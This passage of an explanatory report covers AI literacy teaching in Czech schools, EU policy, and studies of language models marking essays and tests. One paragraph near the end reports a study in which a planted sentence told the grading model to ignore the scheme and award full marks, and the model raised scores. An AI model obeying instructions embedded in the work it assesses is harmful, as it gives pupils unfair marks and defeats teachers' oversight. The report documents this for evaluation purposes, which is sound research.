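The false report also shows how such a mistake could get into a chatbot's answer. People repeated the story in many texts, only some of which said it was untrue, and a model trained on all of them learns to associate the name and the date with the word "death".

Pupils spend the last ten minutes correcting the text and adding a declaration of which program wrote the original account, which claims they changed and where they found the evidence.

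Current chatbots will usually get an event this famous right, so the teacher may have to plant the two mistakes, and should tell the class afterwards. A better exercise for a good class is to ask about something little has been written about, such as the history of their own school. The chatbot is more likely to make mistakes there, and the pupils can check its answer in the town chronicle or with a retired teacher.

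### From the framework curriculum to the classroom

Whether a Czech pupil gets a lesson like this depends on the ministry's framework curriculum, the school's own programme and what the teacher chooses to teach.

The ministry last changed the digital part of the framework in 2021 for basic schools and gymnasiums and in 2023 for vocational schools. The revision introduced a new form of computer science and made digital skills a task for every subject. Schools had several years to adapt.

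| Type of school | Could start | Had to start by | When schools did start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic schools | September 2021 | School year 2024/25 | Half in the first two years |
| Gymnasiums | September 2021 | School year 2025/26 | Most often in the last possible year |
| Vocational schools | 2023 | School year 2025/26 | 69% in 2025 |

The revised digital curriculum has been binding on all three types of school since September 2025. But the ministry issued the 2021 version more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it can hardly have had chatbots in mind. A teacher can justify the lesson on 17 November with the curriculum's general aims, such as verifying information, but this timetable doesn't ensure that every pupil gets such a lesson. If basic schools had as long to adopt a new requirement on AI, the last schools would adopt it three years after the first. A pupil who entered the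 seventh grade in the first year could finish basic school before their school had to change anything.

A wider revision, which teachers call the "big" one, raises the same questions. In 2025, more than a third of basic school leaders wanted information on how computer science and digital skills would fit into it.

Teachers often have to teach a programme they didn't help write. Computer science teachers took part in the digital revision in 74% of schools, but teachers of other subjects did so in only 37%. Checking a chatbot's account of a revolution belongs to history as much as to computing, but a history teacher who had no part in writing the programme may not know that it includes such work. In vocational schools, 28% of teachers couldn't say when their school had started teaching the revised programme.

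The share of schools that gave their teachers some support with AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 91% in 2025. That year, 82% of all schools arranged courses or workshops, 43% offered guides or other materials, and 26% provided individual consultations. Yet the share of teachers who had taken a course on AI stayed at about two thirds. NPI ČR suspects that the same teachers keep taking courses to deepen their knowledge. If so, more courses will do little for the remaining third, and an hour with a colleague might help them more.

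Sixty-eight percent of teachers said they needed further training in AI, more than for any other digital topic, so lack of interest is not the main obstacle. Much of the help comes from outside the ministry. AI dětem ("AI for children"), a Czech non-profit organisation, trains teachers, and its co-founder Eva Nečasová told Keményová that schools now mostly want to know what to allow, what to forbid and how to use the programs safely. Regions also have their own plans. Novinky's *Učitelům pomůže AI, žákům virtuální realita. Střední školy v Česku mění výuku* (2026) describes a project for about twenty secondary schools in the Karlovy Vary region, where teachers are to prepare lessons with ChatGPT and students are to practise technical situations in virtual reality. The neighbouring Ústí region already runs a similar programme. Such programmes are useful, but whether pupils benefit depends on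 where they live.

### The European Commission's package

On 5 November 2026, two days after Novinky's report on the NMS survey appeared online, the European Commission presented a package on education and skills. It includes an AI literacy certificate for 15-year-olds, which the Commission wants to pilot from the 2027/28 school year. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) says that successful students would receive the certificate.

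AI was not the main reason for the package. The European Commission's *Call for evidence Education Package 2040 Roadmap*, which set out the plan in advance, put the decline in basic skills first among three connected problems. It cited falling results in international tests of reading, maths, science and digital skills over 10 to 15 years. In PISA 2025, 33.9% of the EU's 15-year-olds failed to reach the basic level in maths and 31.3% in reading, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026).

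For the certificate, the Commission will first set out what pupils of a given age should know about AI and how schools can assess it, using the framework it made with the OECD. EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026) also lists a joint body through which countries can share trusted AI services for schools, and a "Healthy Screens Pledge" with advice on screen time and online safety. Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026) reports that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's vice-president responsible for education, said the certificate would help pupils understand how AI works, check its answers, spot manipulation and "know when to switch off".

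That is close to what the Czech institute recommends, but the certificate's value will depend on the test. Pupils can memorise a definition of a language model for a multiple-choice question and forget it by the summer. The certificate would be more informative to an employer or a secondary school if pupils had an hour and an internet connection to find the mistakes in a page of text. That kind of test is also slower and more expensive to mark.

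None of this obliges Czech schools to do anything yet. The EU does not control its members' education policies. The package contains two proposals for recommendations by the Council, where national ministers meet. One is on basic skills, and the other is on the teaching profession and includes giving teachers a say in how schools use AI. Both still needed the Council's approval when the Commission presented them. Even if approved, they would not be binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026).

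The ministers seem to agree with the general aim. On 19 November, they approved separate conclusions on AI. The Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) summarises these as a call for people at every stage of life to have the skills to use AI critically and responsibly. A Czech minister who wanted to act on the 61% result among NMS respondents would have support for the idea in Brussels, but would still need to make time for it in the timetable.

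### Whether the lessons work, and when to start

The case for AI lessons is that the way pupils use AI affects how much they learn, as *Friend or foe?* (2026), from the Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, also concludes from experiments. But lessons won't necessarily stop pupils from copying answers, because pupils may know that copying is bad for them and do it anyway.

Experiments with chatbots offer only indirect evidence. In the Nigerian trial, the effect was larger on the whole test, which included digital skills and knowledge of AI, than on English alone, so pupils probably improved in those areas too. But any such gains came from using a chatbot under supervision, not from lessons about AI, and answering questions about AI is easier than using it sensibly at home.

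To test the lessons well, researchers would assign classes to them at random. Some months later, they would give all pupils chatbot texts, some with mistakes, and ask them which statements they believe. They would have to count both the false statements pupils accept and the true ones they reject. Suppose that pupils without the lessons accept 90% of the true statements and 70% of the false ones, while pupils with the lessons accept 60% and 40%. The second group believes fewer falsehoods, but the gap between true and false is 20 points in both groups, so the lessons have only made pupils more suspicious of all statements. If pupils with the lessons accepted 85% and 40%, the gap would be 45 points, and the lessons would have taught them to better tell true statements from false ones.

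PISA 2029 will include an international assessment of media and AI literacy. Most of the Czech pupils who will take it are now in the seventh or eighth grade. It will show how well they do compared with pupils in other countries, but not whether AI lessons were the reason, because schools that teach AI differ from those that don't in many other ways.

When the institute asked teachers when schools should start to teach about AI systematically, 60% said by the fifth grade, when children are 10 or 11, and 83% said by the sixth. More teachers saw this as a job for schools (69%) than for families (22%).

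Schools have good reasons not to start much earlier. A child has to know something about the subject or be able to read another source to notice that a chatbot is wrong, and a seven-year-old often can do neither. Many older pupils can't either. If 27% of Czech 15-year-olds don't reach the basic level in reading, more than a quarter would struggle with the exercise on 17 November however well the teacher explained language models. An extra hour of reading might do more for their AI literacy than an hour on AI. Details of how to phrase a request also go out of date quickly, so what an eight-year-old learns about today's chatbots will be of little use by the time they are fifteen.

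The main argument against waiting until the sixth grade to teach children about AI is that some will already have used a chatbot at home for years, with parents who explain it well, badly or not at all. If schools don't teach about AI until then, they leave children's early habits to chance, and children whose parents know least about AI have the most to lose.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because children can learn about AI without using it. A third-grader can play the game with the hat and learn that a talking program is not a person, without having an account. In the fifth grade, the teacher can type the class's questions into a chatbot on the big screen and let the children argue about the answers. Pupils could start using a chatbot themselves in the sixth or seventh grade, first in lessons and later for homework. Among Generation Z, 61% told NMS that they wanted AI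 taught, and 36% said they would keep it out of lessons. Some supporters might still object to a chatbot in the third grade, while some opponents might accept the game with the hat.

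## How AI marks tests and why few people want it to

Software has marked multiple-choice tests for decades. Language models can now mark short answers and essays too, but their accuracy varies widely with the subject, the school and the model. Researchers who test them mostly recommend using them to help teachers, not to replace them, and under official guidance Czech teachers should set the final mark themselves. Few specialists propose that AI take over marking, as 13% of NMS respondents wanted.

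### From a pupil's answer to a mark

To mark an open answer with a language model, a teacher gives it the task, the marking scheme and the pupil's text. Suppose a biology test asks why a plant dies in a dark cupboard. The scheme gives one point for saying that the plant needs light for photosynthesis and another for saying that photosynthesis makes its food. A pupil writes, "It needs light to make sugar." The model might give one point or two, because the pupil described photosynthesis without naming it. It also writes a comment, such as a reminder to use the term. The teacher can then accept the mark, change it or start again.

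Longer texts need more preparation. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, had several models mark trial exam essays from Estonian schools. They sent each ninth-grade essay to a model nine times, once for each criterion, such as argumentation or punctuation. They included the essay task and a description of what deserved 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, and the model had to explain its reasoning before giving a score. The nine scores added up to at most 27 points. Marking nearly 800 essays with GPT-4.1 cost about 20 dollars.

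A program can mark multiple-choice tests without a language model by comparing the crosses on paper with a key. Czech children already take a test marked partly this way when they apply to secondary schools. Schools scan the answer sheets, software marks the closed questions and people check the result, according to MŠMT, the education ministry. The company Logica built the software to order, according to Cermat's *Poskytnutí požadovaných informací* (2024), a reply from the state examination centre to a member of the public. People mark the open answers. The system cuts the sheets into separate images, two certified markers judge each image independently, and any answer they disagree on is assessed further. Marking the tests of more than 120,000 applicants this way is partly why families wait weeks for the results.

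Software and people can share the marking of short answers. *Down the cascades of Omethi* describes such a system for PISA, evaluated on 3.8 million answers in eleven languages. The system first compares each answer with known wordings, which is very accurate but fails when a pupil phrases something in a new way. A language model, which is less accurate, then tries to mark the remaining answers, and people mark any that are left.

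Essays are the hardest to mark, since nobody can list the right answers in advance. One criterion in the Estonian marking scheme is whether the title is "captivating", and two experienced teachers can easily disagree about that.

### Exact agreement and weighted kappa

Researchers usually test a marking program on work that people have already marked. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of tests to which the program and the person gave the same mark. It treats all errors alike, whatever their size, and a program can score fairly well by luck. In this invented example, a teacher and three programs marked the same ten tests on the Czech scale, where 1 is the best mark and 5 is a fail.

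| Pupil | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Program A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.76 |
| Program B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 0.24 |
| Program C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% | 0.00 |

Programs A and B each match the teacher's mark on five tests, but A is never off by more than one mark, while B is always off by two when it is wrong. Program C gives everyone a 3 and still matches the teacher's mark three times out of ten.

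Weighted kappa separates the three. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives the usual formula:

κ = 1 − Σ w·O / Σ w·E, where w = (u − v)² / (L − 1)².

Here *u* and *v* are the two marks, *L* is the number of marks on the scale, *O* is how often each pair of marks occurred, and *E* is how often it would occur by chance if both markers kept their overall distribution of marks. Because the difference between marks is squared, an error of two marks counts four times as much as an error of one. The term (L − 1)² cancels out, so kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared error expected by chance.

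Program A is off by one mark on five of the ten tests, so its average squared error is 0.5. Pairing each of the teacher's ten marks with each of the program's ten gives 100 pairs, with an average squared difference of 2.06. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5 / 2.06, or 0.76. For program B, kappa is 1 − 2 / 2.64, or 0.24. Program C does exactly as well as chance, so its kappa is 0.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scale on which kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good, and anything higher very good. Program A would count as good on this scale, yet it gave neither of the two best pupils a 1 and it passed the failing pupil. Kappa gives the step from a failing 5 to a passing 4 the same weight as any other step between neighbouring grades, although it may be the only one that matters to the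 pupil.

Kappa can also understate agreement. *Exposía* (2026) warns that it can be misleading when most of the marks are the same. If a teacher gives nine pupils a 1 and one pupil a 2, and a program gives all ten a 1, their marks match on 90% of the tests, but kappa is 0.

Any such figure also needs to be compared with human marking, since teachers disagree with each other. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) therefore first measures how closely three human markers agree and treats the result as an upper limit for the models.

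### How accurate current models are

Li and colleagues collected 65 studies of essay marking by language models, from 2022 to August 2025, and found agreement scores (kappas) from 0.00 to 0.97. Fifty-three used essays in English, none used essays in Czech, and only three clearly dealt with primary school children. The advertised accuracy of a marking program is therefore weak evidence of how well it would mark essays by Czech sixth graders.

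Two studies from countries similar to Czechia in size or school system are more relevant. One is the Estonian study. The other, *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* by Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), used real school-leaving exams and the same scale from 1 to 5 as Czech schools. For newer models, the best evidence is *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* by Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026). In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the instructions and the rest to test the models.

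| Study | Work marked | Program against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | 608 psychology assignments, English | Same of five grade bands: 34–62%; kappa 0.28–0.61 | Correlations of 0.47–0.93 in earlier British research |
| Karjus and colleagues | 1,545 school essays, Estonian | Average error of 2.7–5.0 points out of 27 | 8.5% of essays in the 2024 exam needed a third marker |
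| Kubesch and colleagues | 101 school-leaving exams, German | Same of five marks: 21–33%; kappa 0.23–0.48 | Only one person marked each exam |

The Austrian results are poor. With basic instructions, the model gave the right mark 21% of the time, while random guessing on a five-mark scale would be right 20% of the time. Showing it marked examples helped. The version that was right most often, at 33%, had a kappa of only 0.23. The version with the best kappa, 0.48, was right 31% of the time, but its wrong marks were closer to the correct ones. Kubesch and colleagues used Llama 3.3, a freely available model that few schools could run themselves, since a powerful processor at a computing centre was barely enough for it. It is older and weaker than the models in the British study, so the choice of model probably explains part of the poor performance.

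The problem remains even with better models, as the British results show. At Cambridge, the best single model had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks, which is within the range for two human markers. At Manchester Metropolitan University, the best reached only 0.43, slightly below that range. No model was the best everywhere, and GPT-5.4 was much less reliable in Manchester than a test on Cambridge work alone would have suggested.

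Karjus and colleagues conclude that models can mark Estonian essays about as accurately as people. This is reasonable for the ninth grade, where GPT-4o was off by 2.7 points on average and 67% of its totals fell between the lowest and highest totals possible from the two human markers' points. The conclusion is too favourable to the models for the twelfth grade, where GPT-4.1 gave 4.7 points more than the human average of 13.9 and only 36% of its totals were within the human range. Stricter instructions barely helped. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

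AI models seem to mark best when they can compare an answer with a sample solution, though this isn't always enough. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer (2026) tested 27 models on German law exams. With a sample solution and a marking scheme, the best kappa was 0.91 in public law but only 0.60 in criminal law. Models can also do well in smaller languages. In *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, GPT-4o reached 0.72 on 590 essays by learners of Turkish.

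### Marks that bunch in the middle, and other faults

All three models in the British study gave weak work too many points and strong work too few. They overmarked assignments with a human mark below 50 out of 100 by almost 12 points on average, and undermarked those with 70 or more by about as much. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

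Some of this would also happen with a second human marker. Every mark depends partly on luck, so a very low mark will usually be a little higher when someone else marks the same work. If two teachers' marks are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.7, a 10-point gap in one teacher's marks predicts a 7-point gap in the other's. The models' gap was less than half of that.

The fault is hard to correct. Corsi and colleagues told the models to avoid bunching, but none improved. Stretching the marks afterwards restored the spread but magnified individual errors. Averaging three models' marks didn't help much, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. In Austria, one model gave almost every exam a 3, like program C in the table. For a Czech class, bunching would mean fewer 1s and 5s, so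 it would hurt the best pupils and hide those who most need help.

Programs can also be inconsistent. Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, tested two widely used German tools and found that marks for identical texts varied considerably. Corsi and colleagues found much less variation when they had each model mark the same 165 assignments five times. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of the assignments stayed in the same grade band. They had set the models to be as predictable as possible, which a teacher using an ordinary chatbot usually can't do. Marks that are consistent may still be wrong.

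AI may give well-written answers more credit than they deserve. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each text, such as sentence length and range of vocabulary. The human marks were reliably related to five of these features, and the models' combined marks to twenty. A pupil who understands the French Revolution but writes clumsy Czech, perhaps because the family speaks another language at home, could lose marks in history.

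Bias against particular groups varies from program to program and has to be tested each time. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports no bias by sex, first language or task in the marking of French exam essays, and the programs agreed with the reference marks better than individual human markers did. But Kubesch and colleagues cite an experiment with German pupils of differing cognitive ability in which programs were fair only if their training data included enough pupils like those being marked. Handwriting, which is common in Czech class tests, can also make marking unfair. Kubesch and colleagues had to leave out 44 handwritten exams because their software couldn't read them properly, and scanning errors sometimes counted as the student's mistakes.

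Finally, pupils can write for the program instead of the teacher. Karjus and colleagues added a sentence to 100 essays that told the model to ignore the marking scheme and give full marks. GPT-4.1 then gave every essay a higher score, by an average of 6.4 points out of 27 and by as much as 16. The researchers had not protected the model against this, and a teacher who read the essay would notice the sentence at once. A subtler method is to write like a chatbot. The German tools rated texts more highly when writers copied the tools' suggestions than when they made equally good changes in their own words. GPT-4.1 also gave full marks to 19 of 20 essays that it had written itself. No human had marked those essays, so they may have been excellent, but pupils who can use a chatbot at home have an incentive to hand in such essays.

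### How much time teachers would save

The main argument for machine marking is that it saves teachers time. Kubesch and colleagues cite a study from Lower Saxony in which teachers at academic secondary schools spent 13.6% of their working time on marking and feedback, or about five and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

How much marking time a program would save depends mostly on how carefully the teacher checks its work. The British, Estonian and Austrian studies compared marks and did not time teachers, so the following figures are hypothetical. If a teacher needs six minutes for each of 25 tests, four to read it and two to decide on a mark and write a comment, marking the class takes two and a half hours. If the program suggests marks and comments but the teacher still reads every test, she saves at most 50 minutes, minus the time for scanning.

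A teacher with 25 tests to mark could save two hours by marking only five herself and accepting the program's marks for the rest. Most of the saving and most of the risk come from not reading pupils' work. If the program has made a serious mistake on two of the 25 tests, a random check of five will miss both of them 63% of the time.

AI marking makes more sense for tests that two people now mark. In the Estonian school-leaving exam, two experts mark each essay without seeing each other's marks. Karjus and colleagues suggest that a program could replace one of them, with another person settling large differences. This would halve the first round of human marking, and a person would still read every essay. Something similar could work for the open questions in Czech entrance exams, but not for an ordinary class test, which only one teacher marks.

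### The Czech 13% and a British poll

The British public also opposes machine marking, though less clearly. Tes' *Most adults are against teachers using AI to mark coursework* (2025) reports a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults for Cambridge University Press and Assessment, which owns an exam board. In the poll, 62% opposed and 27% supported teachers using AI to mark coursework, which is work pupils do during a course that counts towards their final grade.

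Support in the YouGov poll was about twice as high as in the NMS survey, and the 14-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. The wording may explain much of it, because YouGov asked about teachers using AI to mark, which leaves the teacher in charge, whereas NMS asked about AI taking over marking. Differences between the countries, the year between the polls and the difference between coursework and class tests may also have contributed.

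NMS could test how much the wording matters by asking half of a new sample whether AI should take over marking and the other half whether teachers should be allowed to use AI to suggest marks that they then check. If support rose from 13% on the first question to, say, 40% on the second, the Czech result would mainly be a rejection of replacing teachers. If it rose only to 18%, people would be objecting to AI having any part in marks.

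The British poll shows that people who oppose machine marking often accept other uses of AI in schools. In the same sample, 59% agreed that teachers should use AI for administrative tasks, and around half wanted its responsible use added to the secondary school curriculum. It is therefore not unusual that 61% of Czechs supported AI lessons while only 13% supported machine marking. Britons' two biggest worries about AI in education were errors and less human contact. More accurate models would help only with the errors.

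### Fairness, responsibility and what teachers learn

Supporters of machine marking can point out that human marking is not very fair either. In Estonia, 96 students appealed against their essay marks in 2024, and 60% of them got a higher mark. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares three examiners who marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.47, compared with 0.71 among three language models. Most of the difference came from three answers to a question that the rules did not settle. A program also doesn't get tired after marking many tests or remember which pupils misbehaved.

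Models can agree with each other and still mark unfairly. In the British study, the models agreed most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were furthest from the human marks. Teachers are strict or lenient in different ways, so a pupil with ten teachers gets a mixture. If all ten used the same program, its errors would affect that pupil's marks in every subject, as well as the marks of every other pupil in the country whose school had bought it.

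A stronger objection is that somebody has to be responsible for the mark. When a parent asks why a child got a 4, that person has to explain the mark and be able to change it. A program can produce an explanation, but it can write a convincing one for a 3 just as easily, and a teacher who has not read the test can only repeat what the program wrote.

Teachers also learn from marking. A teacher who sees nine pupils in a row add the denominators of two fractions knows what to teach the next day. A program could report the same mistake in a summary, perhaps more reliably than a tired teacher. But a teacher is more likely to notice that a usually careful girl has handed in half a page of scribbles, or to know that her parents are divorcing. This matters more for a class test than for a national exam, where the marker never meets the pupil.

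These objections are much weaker if the teacher marks first and then compares the results with the program's. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) recommends using AI in a similar way, as a "second grader". The correlation between the model's marks and the instructors' ranged from 0.45 to 0.87 depending on the question, so a disagreement would sometimes reveal a teacher's mistake and sometimes the program's. The order matters because a teacher who sees the program's 3 before reading the test may find reasons to agree with it. Comparing the marks makes marking fairer, but it takes longer than marking alone.

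*Who Graded Me?* (Štolfová, 2026) describes a semester of an academic writing course at Masaryk University in which ChatGPT, Gemini or one of two instructors was chosen at random to assess each weekly assignment. The Czech students answered questions about their trust in AI at the beginning and end of the semester. This is a better way to learn whether experience changes people's minds than asking adults who have probably never had a machine mark their work.

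### What the law allows

The legal guide *Umělá inteligence a právo ve škole* lets Czech teachers ask a chatbot for advice on assessing pupils, as long as they leave out personal details. But the teacher must decide on the final mark and be able to explain and defend it, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly important effects on a person. The guide counts school marks among these decisions. It therefore already rules out what NMS asked about, if the question is taken literally.

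The guide also promises teachers that a chatbot will give them an "objective view" and save them time. That was optimistic in 2024 and looks more so now, because even newer models strongly favour polished language and marks in the middle of the scale.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them. The Act classifies systems by risk, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses. As Karjus and colleagues explain, these include evaluating learning outcomes, deciding on admission to a school and assigning people to an educational path. A program that marks tests falls under the first. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in education is high-risk, so a program that only helps a teacher draft a worksheet would normally not be.

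High-risk systems are allowed, but their developers will have to manage the risks, use suitable data, document how the system works and enable human oversight. Karjus and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic national exam, with no meaningful human control, would not be acceptable. Oversight also has to involve checking the suggested marks, which a teacher who approves 25 in a minute has hardly done. The position is less clear for schools that use an ordinary chatbot for marking than for those that buy a marking program, because the chatbot's developer may not have intended it for that purpose.

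These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, shortly before NMS ran its survey. The EU postponed them with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force in late July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a Czech school that wants to try machine marking has to rely mainly on data protection law and its own judgment.
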